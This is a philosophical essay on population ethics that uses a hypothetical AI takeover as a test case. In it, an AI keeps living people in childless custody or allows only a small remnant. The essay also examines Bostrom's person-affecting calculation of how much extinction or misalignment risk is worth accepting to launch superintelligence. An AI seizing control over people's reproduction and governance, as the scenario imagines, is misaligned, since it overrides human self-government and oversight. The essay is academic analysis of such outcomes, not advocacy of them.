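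Presentists also can't explain why the mirror case seems so much worse by pointing to people on Earth losing their freedom and their hope of descendants, because they lose both in either case. A presentist who counts unfulfilled wishes can point out that most people on Earth would hate the idea of such a colony. But on that account, a child's 73 years of agony matter only because they go against the wishes of strangers who never hear of them, and wouldn't matter at all if people on Earth were indifferent.

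Thornley describes a woman called Nikita, who makes things slightly worse for people who exist anyway to prevent a huge number of awful lives. Her act seems right, but it is wrong on any view that ignores the welfare of additional people, whether their lives are good or bad. Similarly, suppose someone on Earth could shut down the colony before the first birth, but would get a mild headache from doing so. A presentist would have to say that shutting it down made things slightly worse, even though presentists would care about each child once it was born.

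### Counting only the bad lives

The strict asymmetric view fixes this fault by counting additional lives only if they are bad. On this view, it is bad to create the child with a short life of pain, whom Beckstead calls the Wretched Child, but neither good nor bad to create the couple's Happy Child. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry.

The judgement about the Happy Child has some appeal. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* discusses Broome's example of a couple who stay childless because they expect to have better lives without children. Many people think the child's potential wellbeing gives the couple no moral reason at all to have it. According to this intuition, adding a person is neutral if their wellbeing falls within a certain range. Broome leaves open whether the range has an upper limit. If it does, adding a wonderful enough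 life would be good, and an ordinary future full of such lives could again be far better than the childless custody.

It is unclear how widely people share this intuition. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that participants thought it bad to create unhappy people but also good to create happy ones. The first finding supports the asymmetric view on the Wretched Child, and the second counts against it on the Happy Child. But participants also preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, so their judgements are not a reliable guide on their own. Participants prompted to reflect gave more weight to total welfare.

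A third version of the custody helps to compare the theories. Here the children in the hidden colony have good lives, and people on Earth still never learn of them. The table gives the value of each version in billions of years of good life, counting a year of misery as exactly as bad as a good year is good.

| Theory | No births | Miserable births | Good births | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 299 | 299 | 299 | All three level |
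| Necessitarianism | 299 | 299 | 299 | All three level |
| Strict asymmetric view | 299 | −681 | 299 | No births and good births level, miserable births last |
| Total view | 299 | −681 | 1,279 | Good births first, no births second, miserable births last |

Necessitarians could rank the good colony above the miserable one if the AI grew the same embryos in both and had no other option. But adding the option of no births would make them stop counting the children and rank the two colonies equally again, as with the extra setting on the hidden program.

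The strict asymmetric view is believable about the miserable colony, but its defenders still have to explain why only bad lives count. They usually say that a miserable child is a victim, whereas a happy child who is never born is not. Beckstead replies that a happy child who is born is a beneficiary. He adds that cases where the same people exist either way give no reason to count only complaints, because counting benefits always favours the same option. Suppose Bob has a welfare of 5 and Tom 15 under one option, and Bob has 20 and Tom 10 under another. Bob can complain of losing 15 under the first option, and Tom can complain of losing only 5 under the second, so counting complaints favours the second. Counting benefits also favours the second, because Bob gains 15 under it and Tom gains only 5 under the first.

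### How the repair favours an empty world

The ordinary future also contains some miserable lives. Suppose births continue for one more century and 5 percent of the people born have lives as miserable as those in the colony. This adds 49 billion years of misery. On the strict asymmetric view, the other 95 percent of later lives add no value, however good they are, so the ordinary future is worth 283 billion years, less than the 299 billion of the childless custody.

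The ordinary future starts 33 billion years ahead of childless custody because living people do better in it, and later lives can only reduce that lead. Over a century of births, about 450 million miserable lives, or 3.4 percent of the total, would erase it. If Sagan's 500 trillion people are still to come, one miserable life in 1.5 million would be enough. At one in 150,000, even painless extinction today would be better than the ordinary future.

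Beckstead makes this objection with a case called Mostly Good or Extinction. In one future, nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a very small percentage have a painful disease that makes their lives not worth living. In the other future, nobody exists. The first seems better, but it is worse on the strict asymmetric view. Beckstead thinks people ordinarily accept a trade-off between good and bad lives, but the strict view allows no such trade-off because it gives good lives no weight.

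The same problem arises with a single birth. In another of Beckstead's cases, a mother chooses between two options. One gives her child a 99.99 percent chance of a rich and flourishing life and a 0.01 percent chance of a life not worth living. The other guarantees the child a life that is neither good nor bad. The strict asymmetric view favours the neutral life because the risk to the child counts and the benefits don't.

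Some philosophers accept the verdict about an empty world. Knutsson (2024) holds that the best possible population size is zero and that some people's happiness can never make up for other people's suffering. Clark Wolf, whose work Knutsson recommends, ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. Knutsson also cites Benatar's point that nobody can consent to being born. Critics, Knutsson notes, often assume that a theory must be wrong if it condemns having children. Someone who already doubts that having children is acceptable has no reason to assume this.

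Knutsson goes further and denies that there is any positive welfare. On this view, happiness is only the absence of things like pain and unmet need. Christoph Fehige makes a related argument about preferences. He compares a life with every preference satisfied to a barrel filled to the rim, and one frustrated preference to a glass of water taken out. The barrel is still nearly full, but it can never be more than full. So having a person with every preference satisfied is no better than having no person, and having a person with one frustrated preference is slightly worse.

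The mirror case gives some support to the claim about trade-offs. Suppose the AI added a second hidden colony of 13.3 billion happy people. On the total view, they would exactly make up for the 13.3 billion in pain, making the outcome as good as the childless custody. Many readers will still find the childless custody far better, since the happy colonists do nothing for the people in pain. It is harder to prefer the childless custody to a future in which one person in a million is miserable and everyone else is trying to help. Yet anyone who rejects all such trade-offs has to treat both cases the same way.

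If positive welfare does not exist, Knutsson suggests, we could rank outcomes by illbeing alone. This creates a different difficulty, because painless extinction today would rank above the childless custody, where people will have some toothache and grief over the next 120 years. The ranking doesn't make killing permissible, but it means that even a long and contented life is at best neutral.

### Clare's choice

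Adding a penalty for misery doesn't help with the choice between good lives. Parfit compares three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty unless she takes a painless treatment that would let the child live to eighty. Sarah can only have children who would die at forty. Clare would have a child who would die at forty if she conceived now, but if she waited two months she would conceive a different child, who would live to eighty.

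Refusing the treatment would be much worse for Ruth's child, so Ruth should take it. Most people also think that Sarah may have a child, since its life would probably be well worth living, and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare conceives now, this isn't worse for her child, who would otherwise never have existed. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

Presentism gives no guidance on which child Clare should conceive, because neither exists yet. Necessitarianism gives none either, because each child's existence depends on her choice. The strict asymmetric view counts neither life, because both are good. Looking for a victim doesn't help either, because Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Clare alone acts wrongly, the reason must be the other child she could have had.

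In a larger version set in the custody, suppose the AI allows a century of births but decides whether they produce 13.3 billion people who live to forty or 13.3 billion different people who live to eighty. People now alive do equally well either way. The second group would have 532 billion more years of good life, yet all three theories rank the two outcomes equally. Comparing these outcomes, unlike judging the childless custody, doesn't require deciding whether more people are better than fewer.

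Parfit thought such cases give decisive reasons to reject the narrow principles, on which nothing can be bad or wrong if it is worse for no one. He believed it makes no moral difference that the people affected would otherwise never have existed. Others, who hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, think we have a reason to produce the better-off people, but a weaker one than if the same people would exist either way. This view gives some weight to people whose existence depends on the choice, so presentists and necessitarians can't adopt it without changing their theories.

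### Theories that match possible people

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham tries to keep the asymmetry and still explain why Clare should wait. On Meacham's theory, an option harms each person who exists under it by the difference between their welfare and the highest welfare they could have had under any available option. Not existing counts as zero welfare in this comparison, but people who never exist cannot be harmed. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

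This alone would not help Clare, because her two possible children are different people. Meacham therefore matches as many people as possible across the options and treats each matched pair as one person. This pairs the child who lives to forty with the one who lives to eighty, so conceiving now does forty years of harm and waiting does none.

To apply this to the custody, suppose someone could choose whether the AI takes over. If the alternative is an ordinary future with no miserable lives, the custody does 33 billion years of harm to living people and the ordinary future does none, so the chooser must pick the ordinary future. But if 5 percent of later lives are miserable, the ordinary future does 49 billion years of harm, and the chooser must pick the custody. Meacham's theory solves Clare's problem but still favors an empty world, as the strict asymmetric view does.

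Meacham replies that extinction cases distract us with thoughts about people's wishes and their right to have children. Meacham also replies that a couple's choice to have a child need not lead to more harm than a choice not to, since both affect many later lives. The second reply works for one couple but not for the custody, where no one is born later whom the AI's choice could harm. The first reply is stronger, but it doesn't apply to another of Beckstead's cases. Space explorers find a planet where very happy beings will probably evolve, though a few might have lives not worth living, and they destroy it to remove that risk. This seems wrong even though the planet has no inhabitants whose wishes or rights could distract us.

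Meacham prefers to test the asymmetry with a deity who can create a large population of well-off people, either with or without two extra people, one with a life as good as you like and the other with a life just short of worth living. Meacham doesn't find it counterintuitive that the deity should leave both out. But the deity creates many good lives either way, and one bad life among so many matters little, so the case doesn't show that we should accept the loss of all the good ones.

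The matching procedure can require the custody even when no later life is bad. Suppose the alternatives to the custody are two ordinary futures that are equally good for people now alive. In one, half of the 13.3 billion later people live to 60 and half to 90. In the other, half live to 70 and half to 80. Meacham's rules match the shorter lives with each other and the longer lives with each other, so in each future 6.65 billion people live ten years less than their counterparts. Each future therefore does 66.5 billion years of harm, twice as much as the custody, so the chooser must pick the custody. If the choice were between the custody and just one of these futures, the chooser would have to pick the future.

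Meacham discusses a smaller case of this kind, in which the options are to create nobody, two people with welfare of 5 and 10, or two with 6 and 9. The theory requires creating nobody. Meacham defends this by arguing that adding an option can change which others are permissible. That is plausible when the new option gives the same number of people much better lives, but it is much less plausible that humanity should die out because two good futures distribute long lives differently.

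Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sketches a theory that permits more futures in which some people are happy and others miserable. It uses Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. On this theory, the happiness of future people never requires anyone to create them, but it can justify creating a population that includes some miserable people.

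To compare two options, Thomas adds up three things. The first is the difference in total welfare for people who exist under both. The second is the difference for people who exist under only one, counting equal numbers from each option. The third is the total welfare of any extra people in the larger option, counted only if it is negative. When outcomes are uncertain, Thomas uses expected numbers and expected welfare instead of actual ones. The theory can therefore recommend the 99.99 percent chance of a flourishing life that the strict asymmetric view rejects.

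On Thomas's theory, the ordinary future is better than the custody even if 5 percent of later lives are miserable. Later people have positive welfare in total, so they don't count against the ordinary future, and it is better because living people would lose 33 billion years under the custody. The miserable colony is much worse than no births, while the good colony and no births are both permissible. Clare must wait, because she has one child either way and the child she would have later would live longer.

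The theory still gives no reason to continue humanity for the sake of those who would be born. In Voluntary Extinction, where living people are a little better off without children, the version Thomas sketches requires them to let humanity end, because it forbids adding happy people if that makes existing people any worse off. A less strict version permits either choice. Thomas also limits the sketch to choices between two options, because the asymmetry tends to produce circular rankings when there are more.

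Both theories also weaken the principle that originally made person-affecting views attractive, which is that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. Thornley notes that this principle is hard to reconcile with the claim that Clare must have the healthier child. Meacham and Thomas get the right answer by comparing a child with a different child who takes its place.

### Whether the objection needs the childless custody

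Critics can reject presentism and necessitarianism without mentioning the childless custody. They need only the premise that creating lives of unrelieved pain makes things worse, which Knutsson accepts and Meacham and Thomas build into their theories. An objection based on the childless custody relies on the more controversial premise that the absence of good lives makes things worse. Clare's choice provides a second argument, which also counts against the strict asymmetric view.

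The mirror case also complicates the claim that presentists leave out only impersonal value. Particular people in the colony suffer, and their pain is bad for them in the ordinary sense, even if never existing would not have been better for them. Presentism is therefore incomplete even as an account of what is good and bad for people.

The childless custody is still useful for testing whether good lives are worth adding. A person could give up presentism because of the miserable colony, accept Thomas's theory, and still think the childless custody is worse than the ordinary future only because of what living people lose. Neither the colony nor Clare's choice gives that person a reason to think otherwise.

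## A version that allows just enough births for humanity to continue

The childless custody prevents a great many good lives, and it also ends humanity. People who see no reason to create someone for that person's own sake might still mind the end of humanity.

To separate the two losses, suppose the AI permits 125 births a year, chooses the parents by lottery, and otherwise behaves as in the childless custody. Each person born lives for eighty years, so about 10,000 people remain once everyone alive at the takeover has died. The AI keeps the population at that size indefinitely.

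For people alive at the takeover, this version is almost the same as the childless one, because only about one in a million of the births they would have had still happens. Presentists should therefore give it the same 90 percent, unless knowing that a few people will succeed them relieves the despair that Scheffler expects in an infertile world. The figures here assume that it does not.

Over ten million years, 125 births a year add up to 1.25 billion people, who live 100 billion years in total. On the total view, this is a small gain. It is less than a third of the years that people now alive have left, and it raises the custody's value from 6 to 8 millionths of the value of an ordinary future with Sagan's 500 trillion people.

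| What counts | Childless custody | 10,000-person custody | Ordinary future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism (billions of years of life) | 299 | 299 | 332 |
| Total view (billions of years of life) | 299 | 399 | 50 million |
| Humanity's continued existence | Ends in about 120 years | Continues | Continues |

The last two rows would reverse if the AI instead allowed births at today's rate for a century and then stopped them. Another 13.3 billion people would be born, which on the total view would be far better than the 10,000-person custody. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would prefer the smaller population that continues.

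### Reasons to keep humanity going

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is to respond properly to humanity's final value, the value it has for its own sake. Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.

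As Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’*, Frick bases this value on capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. He adds that people can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns's example is the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can want to preserve without wanting a second one. So Frick can explain why someone would want humanity to last without wanting the Earth to be as crowded as possible.

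But Finneron-Burns points out that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If the value belongs to individual humans, people can fully respect it without creating more humans. If it belongs to humanity as a whole, humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. The 125 births a year provide that replacement, whether or not existing is good for the people born.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose you can either add something worth 5 without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Someone who only maximises value is indifferent, but Cohen would keep the existing thing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists his three grounds for this bias: a thing's relationship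 to particular people, its being the particular valuable thing it is, and the idea that we should accept some things as given. The second ground matters most here, because it would apply to humanity even if nobody were attached to it.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes several ways to justify such a bias and favours one he calls "object-affecting". The name suggests a parallel that presentists may like, since humanity's end happens to something that already exists, while the failure to create a happy child happens to nobody.

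Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, starts instead from what people already care about. He argues that valuing something involves being attached to it and wanting it to last. Nobody can be attached to a particular person who does not exist yet, but people can be attached to humanity or music and want it to continue. In a review of the book, Greaves sets out four kinds of reason Scheffler gives for caring about future generations. First, much of what people do is worth more if others come after them. Second, many people love humanity. Third, other things they value, such as dancing and friendship, would disappear with it. Fourth, the generations depend on one another, which gives them reasons of reciprocity.

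Greaves objects that some of these reasons only describe what people care about. They replace the question "Why worry about future generations?" with "Why love humanity?", which is not much easier to answer. If the answer is that future generations matter anyway, Scheffler's account depends on the broadly utilitarian one it was meant to replace.

The pursuit of knowledge is a more specific reason for humanity to continue. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be a shame because humanity has long projects to complete. Bennett gave no weight to the welfare of possible people but still wanted humanity to continue, which he regarded as a personal preference. Knutzen's main example is science, which people can advance only over many generations. Justice is not a reason of this kind, because the duty to make institutions fair applies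 only if there are people to live under them. Knutzen also notes that Scheffler's account would allow culture to stand still forever, as long as the things people value survived.

Others would most regret the loss of moral agency. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, observes that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Without humans, nobody would be left to ask what is just and try to bring it about.

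### Whether humanity has value apart from its members

Theunissen starts, in *The Value of Humanity*, from the idea that whatever is good is good for someone. On this view, people have value partly because they benefit one another as daughters, teachers or friends. This makes it hard to say what is bad about an empty Earth, since nobody there lacks a teacher or a friend. Frick's argument requires that something can have value without being good for anyone.

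Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects them eventually to favour ending the species.

An invented comparison can test whether attachment is the only reason to want humanity to continue. Suppose 1.25 billion happy people lived on a distant planet within a single century, after which their civilisation ended. On another planet, the same number lived equally happy lives, but over ten million years. Nobody on Earth ever knew of either civilisation. If the second history seems better, the reason cannot be the number of happy lives or the attachment of anyone on Earth. It could be that it is good for a civilisation to last, or what its members achieved in the extra time. A reader who finds the two histories equally good has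 little reason to care about the 10,000-person custody beyond the lives in it.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. Cohen's bias applies only to things valuable on the whole, and humans are capable of profound evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans are also destroying other things worth conserving. Over the last 500 years, extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as in the five great mass extinctions. Someone who values every species for its own sake might rank the 10,000-person custody above the ordinary future, because humanity would survive in numbers too small to threaten much else.

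### What a captive remnant keeps

In one case in *‘Humanity’*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive, who can survive and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, but Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is over. She thinks the same of a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and of a world in which everyone's life is wretched. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing.

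The 10,000 are better off than any of these survivors, but how much of humanity they preserve depends on the AI. It might let them run schools and laboratories and settle their own quarrels. Or it might answer every question before anyone can investigate it, and choose each person's work and friends. The species would survive under the second arrangement too, but a woman brought up under it could be healthy and cheerful all her life without ever making an important decision.

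Wallace argues that people love humanity as a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings, not just as a biological species. He notes that conditions that meet everyone's basic needs could still be hostile to real cultural achievement. Frick likewise wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive. He imagines generations that each begin with no knowledge of the one before, and says that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost even though the species survived. The AI could cause this by raising every child apart from older people.

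If the AI has already discovered everything that humans could, the 10,000 can learn physics but not advance it. On Knutzen's account, the births would then do little to complete humanity's unfinished business.

Some people who value excellence apart from welfare might even prefer the childless custody. Mogensen suggests that averaging excellence is more plausible than adding it up, and gives the example of the director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career would arguably have been greater if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. Ten million years of pleasant but minor work could similarly lower humanity's average, though not by much, since far more than 1.25 billion people have already lived.

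Even a remnant that runs its own schools and laboratories lacks something many people seem to value. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the value of humanity's survival and is certain to last, while the ordinary future has a 20 percent chance of ending in extinction very soon. If only survival mattered, we should choose custody. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they also value self-government, a large population, or the variety of languages and ways of life that 10,000 people could not maintain.

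### Archives and machine successors

The AI could also preserve human culture without preserving any humans. In one version of the childless custody, the AI maintains an archive of every book, painting and film for ten million years. In another, it destroys it all on the day the last person dies. Someone who thinks a painting has value even if nobody ever sees it will prefer the first. But the things Scheffler expects to vanish include activities such as singing, family celebrations and jokes, and a recording that nobody hears does not keep these going. Anyone who thinks the fate of the archive matters much less than whether 10,000 people are alive to use it must care mainly about the activities.

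The childless custody would leave behind an AI that has no welfare, even if that AI counts as part of humanity. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Taken literally, this includes the AI, so the custody would not end humanity. But *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on the subject, also cites his description of an "uninhabited society", which builds advanced technology but contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. The custody would leave something very similar, because its machines could prove theorems and compose symphonies but nobody would enjoy the results.

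Successors who had welfare would be harder to dismiss. Suppose the AI maintained 10,000 conscious machines with minds copied from human brains instead of 10,000 humans. The machines remember human history, write novels, argue about justice and enjoy their lives. On the total view, this is as good as the 10,000-person custody if their lives are as good and as long. Ord would count any new moral agents as part of humanity. Derek Shiller argues that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Cohen's bias counts against this exchange even if the successors would be better.

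Finneron-Burns thinks the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. She suggests using Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value to explain why human bodies matter. Objectively, it makes no difference who does science, but it matters to us that humans do it. This explains why people would mind being replaced, but it doesn't show that anything would be lost from a neutral point of view, so it supports Scheffler more than Frick.

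Mogensen observes that what we should count as human depends on why we care about survival. People who want to conserve what exists will look for successors whose minds and bodies resemble ours. Those who care more about which values govern the future could accept very strange descendants, provided they became strange for good reasons. If an AI seized control and installed machines as our successors, the first group might be satisfied with close enough copies of us, but the second would have to ask whether humans could have endorsed the change.

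### Combining presentism with the value of humanity

Presentists can accept that humanity is valuable in itself and still ignore the welfare of unborn people. The claim that only existing people's welfare counts can mean that no one else's welfare counts or, more strongly, that nothing else counts at all. Presentists who value humanity in itself accept only the weaker claim.

Let H be the value of humanity's continuation, measured in years of good life. The ordinary future is then worth E + H, and the childless custody is still worth (1 − L)E. The childless custody would be worth only 10 percent of the ordinary future if H were about 2.7 trillion years, or eight times the combined years that everyone now alive has left.

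Such a large H can make killing almost everyone better than the childless custody. Suppose the AI painlessly killed everyone except 10,000 people, who then carried on as in the 10,000-person custody. If their survival preserved all of H, this would be better than the childless custody whenever H was more than 299 billion years. Anyone who cannot accept this must set H at 299 billion years or less, and so must rate the childless custody at 47 percent of the ordinary future or more. If the survivors preserved only half of H, that minimum would fall to 32 percent. The total view ranks the childless custody above the killing, because the survivors' descendants would have only 100 billion years of life.

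A defender can refuse to measure welfare and humanity's survival on the same scale. Cohen thought his conservatism was incompatible with maximising value, and someone can cherish humanity without thinking its survival justifies every sacrifice. Mogensen replies that a ranking of outcomes can give weight to how long valuable things last. A presentist who wants to call the childless custody a much worse outcome needs such a ranking, and so has to say how much weight it gives to survival.

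The combined view answers the reductio based on Voluntary Extinction. It allows one outcome to be worse than another without being worse for anyone alive, so its defenders can agree with Beckstead that the end of humanity would be a great loss even if everyone chose it. But they then concede the critic's main point, that presentism is not a complete theory of what makes outcomes better or worse. The critic still has not shown that the happiness of unborn people counts. Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with Frick about the value of humanity, but see no reason why possible people could not also have claims.

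Contractualists cannot appeal to the value of humanity in the same way. Finneron-Burns (2017) argues in *What's wrong with human extinction?* that, under contractualism, the loss of rational life and civilisation cannot make extinction wrong.

The combination is also harder to defend for people who reject presentism but still think that adding happy people is neutral. They want to say that it is better for Clare to add a child who would live to eighty than one who would live to forty. If adding either child were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. So "neutral” has to mean something looser, such as neither better nor worse but not exactly equal. Mogensen warns that such neutral additions can cancel out good things. Humanity's survival in the 10,000-person custody comes with 1.25 billion new people, and adding them might cancel out the good of survival,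 so it may no longer follow that this custody is better than the childless one. Presentists avoid this problem by giving all those people a weight of exactly zero, but then they cannot say that Clare should wait.

If the AI keeps the 10,000 in constant pain, Frick can say that humanity is no longer flourishing and has lost the value that made it worth preserving. But H is then zero, not negative, so presentists still have to rank this outcome as equal to the childless custody. A zero value for H causes a similar problem with the miserable colony.

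The strict asymmetric view counts that pain, and including H makes the view less favourable to an empty world. With one more century of births and 5 percent of later lives miserable, the ordinary future came out 16 billion years worse than the childless custody, so an H of more than 16 billion years would put the ordinary future ahead. But if 5 percent of Sagan's 500 trillion people were miserable, there would be 2.5 quadrillion years of misery, and H would have to be about 7,500 times the total years of life that everyone now alive has left.

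## A real calculation that counts only existing people: Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Launching a superintelligence is a gamble, and the childless custody is one possible outcome, so nobody is likely to choose directly between it and the ordinary future. In a working paper circulating by February 2026, Bostrom calculates how large a gamble is worth taking if only people now alive count. He calls this a person-affecting stance, but it amounts to presentism applied to years of life.

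### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. Without one, they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that if the superintelligence works as intended, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever 1,400 times the chance of success is more than 40. A 1 in 35 chance of success is enough, so launching can raise life expectancy even if the risk of killing everyone is as high as 97 percent.

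The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, with no improvement in quality of life, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery, because people will die anyway without a launch.

In the next model, people can delay the launch. Research makes a launch safer each year, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. By Bostrom's formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. Another year of research would then make success about 2 percentage points more likely. But each person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year and missing a launch with an 81 percent chance of success, which cancels the gain. If the risk starts at 50 percent,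 it takes 9.4 years to reach this point.

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best wait for the same starting risk and the same rate of research.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None: every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years |

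A more detailed model divides the wait into stages. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In one version, research cuts the risk by 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the next year. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch.

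### Adding custody to the model

Risk in these models means the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk of building a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than the tolerable risk of extinction, plausibly 100 percent, because such an AI might spare some or all people. He does not model how the survivors would live, but one could extend his models to include the childless custody.

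Let g, c and d be the chances of a good outcome, custody and death, which add up to 1. Let q be the quality of a year in custody compared with an ordinary year today. People in custody have ordinary lifespans, so launching gives each person an expected 1400g + 40qc ordinary years. Presentists should launch if this is more than 40.

If q is 0.9, matching the 10 percent loss in the basic case, presentists should launch even with only a 2 percent chance of a good outcome, a 90 percent chance of custody and an 8 percent chance of death. The good outcome contributes 28 expected years and custody contributes 32.4, for a total of 60.4. If every failure killed everyone, the total would be only 28 and they should refuse.

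The next table compares this gamble with never launching. For the total view, it assumes that Sagan's 500 trillion people will be born if nobody launches or if the launch succeeds.

| Result of launching | Chance | Change in expected years per living person | Change on the total view, in quadrillions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 2% | +27.2 | Almost 0 |
| Custody | 90% | −3.6 | −45 |
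| Death | 8% | −3.2 | −4 |
| Total | 100% | +20.4 | −49 |

As in the basic case, custody is a tenth as bad as death for presentists and almost as bad as death on the total view. Custody accounts for most of the loss on the total view here because it is much more likely than death.

A successful superintelligence might also make a much larger future possible, for example by settling other star systems. If success made the future more than 50 times as large, even the total view would favour this gamble over never launching. But waiting for a safer launch would usually be better still. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower the risk of losing that future.

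Custody seems nearly harmless to presentists only if they compare it with never launching. Getting the equivalent of 36 good years instead of 1,400 is a loss of 97 percent, and an ordinary lifetime is hardly better. In the timing model, presentists have almost as much reason to avoid custody as to avoid death. If every failure led to custody instead of death, they should launch at a risk of 19.1 percent instead of 18.6, which would shorten their wait by only three months.

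This changes if the AI shares its medicine. Suppose people in custody also live for 1,400 years, still with no children and a q of 0.9. Custody is then 90 percent as good as success, so presentists have little reason to care whether an AI is aligned as long as it spares the living.

### What the critics object to

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores future generations and is based mostly on people's wellbeing rather than on what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to a thousand, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to say that they misunderstand their own interests. He also thinks that developers should not launch without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

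The demand for consent is about who may take the gamble, not how good its results would be. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. Consent could still affect the results. People might hate living under an AI that a few developers had released without asking them, which would lower q. But in the example, presentists should launch as long as q is above one third.

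Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97 percent risk of everyone dying the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the certain deaths horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the risk to everyone is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

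The same is true of the gamble involving custody. Suppose that a fixed 2 percent of people get long lives and go on having children, 90 percent live out childless lives in custody, and 8 percent die, instead of everyone sharing one fate. Expected years per person are still 60.4, so the two cases are equal in the model. But humanity is certain to survive in this version, whereas in the original it has a 98 percent chance of ending.

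Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when launching raises life expectancy, but not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Someone who objects to unequal outcomes could consistently prefer the shared gamble. But this doesn't help a presentist who only adds up years of life, because neither inequality nor humanity's survival affects the total.

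Other readers objected that people who exist now care about their children's lives and the world's future as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. The effects cancel only because people in both groups exist and care about each other. A wish for humanity to continue has no such opposing concern to offset it, and Bostrom accepts that it would need a separate analysis.

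A rough calculation shows how strong that wish would have to be. In the example, launching gives each person an extra 20.4 years and has a 98 percent chance of ending humanity. If every extra year is equally valuable, people should refuse only when humanity's survival is worth more to them than 20.8 years of their own lives. But few people value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Applied directly to years of life, the curve Bostrom uses for diminishing value makes the longer life worth about 14 times as much. People should then refuse the gamble if humanity's survival matters to them about 11 percent as much as the rest of their own lives, which is a fairly modest degree of concern for a presentist who counts people's wishes to require.

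One critic applied the model to earlier generations. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had offered a 4 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96 percent chance that everyone would die. Under the model, people with 40 years left should have accepted, and if they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Presentists can accept this conclusion, but it means that every generation should be willing to make itself the last if the prize is large enough.

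### One voice in a parliament

Bostrom told his critics that he was not arguing that the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it makes sense to work out the implications of each part before combining them. In the preface to the paper's online version, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside because of the paper's length, and that he might never finish it. Häggström answers that Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

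A simple choice shows what happens when people combine presentism with other views. Suppose they can choose either the childless custody for certain or an ordinary future with a 15 percent chance of immediate, painless extinction. Custody is worth 36 good years to each person alive, and the ordinary future is worth an expected 34, so presentists choose custody. Believers in the total view choose the ordinary future because it has an 85 percent chance of leading to all the later lives.

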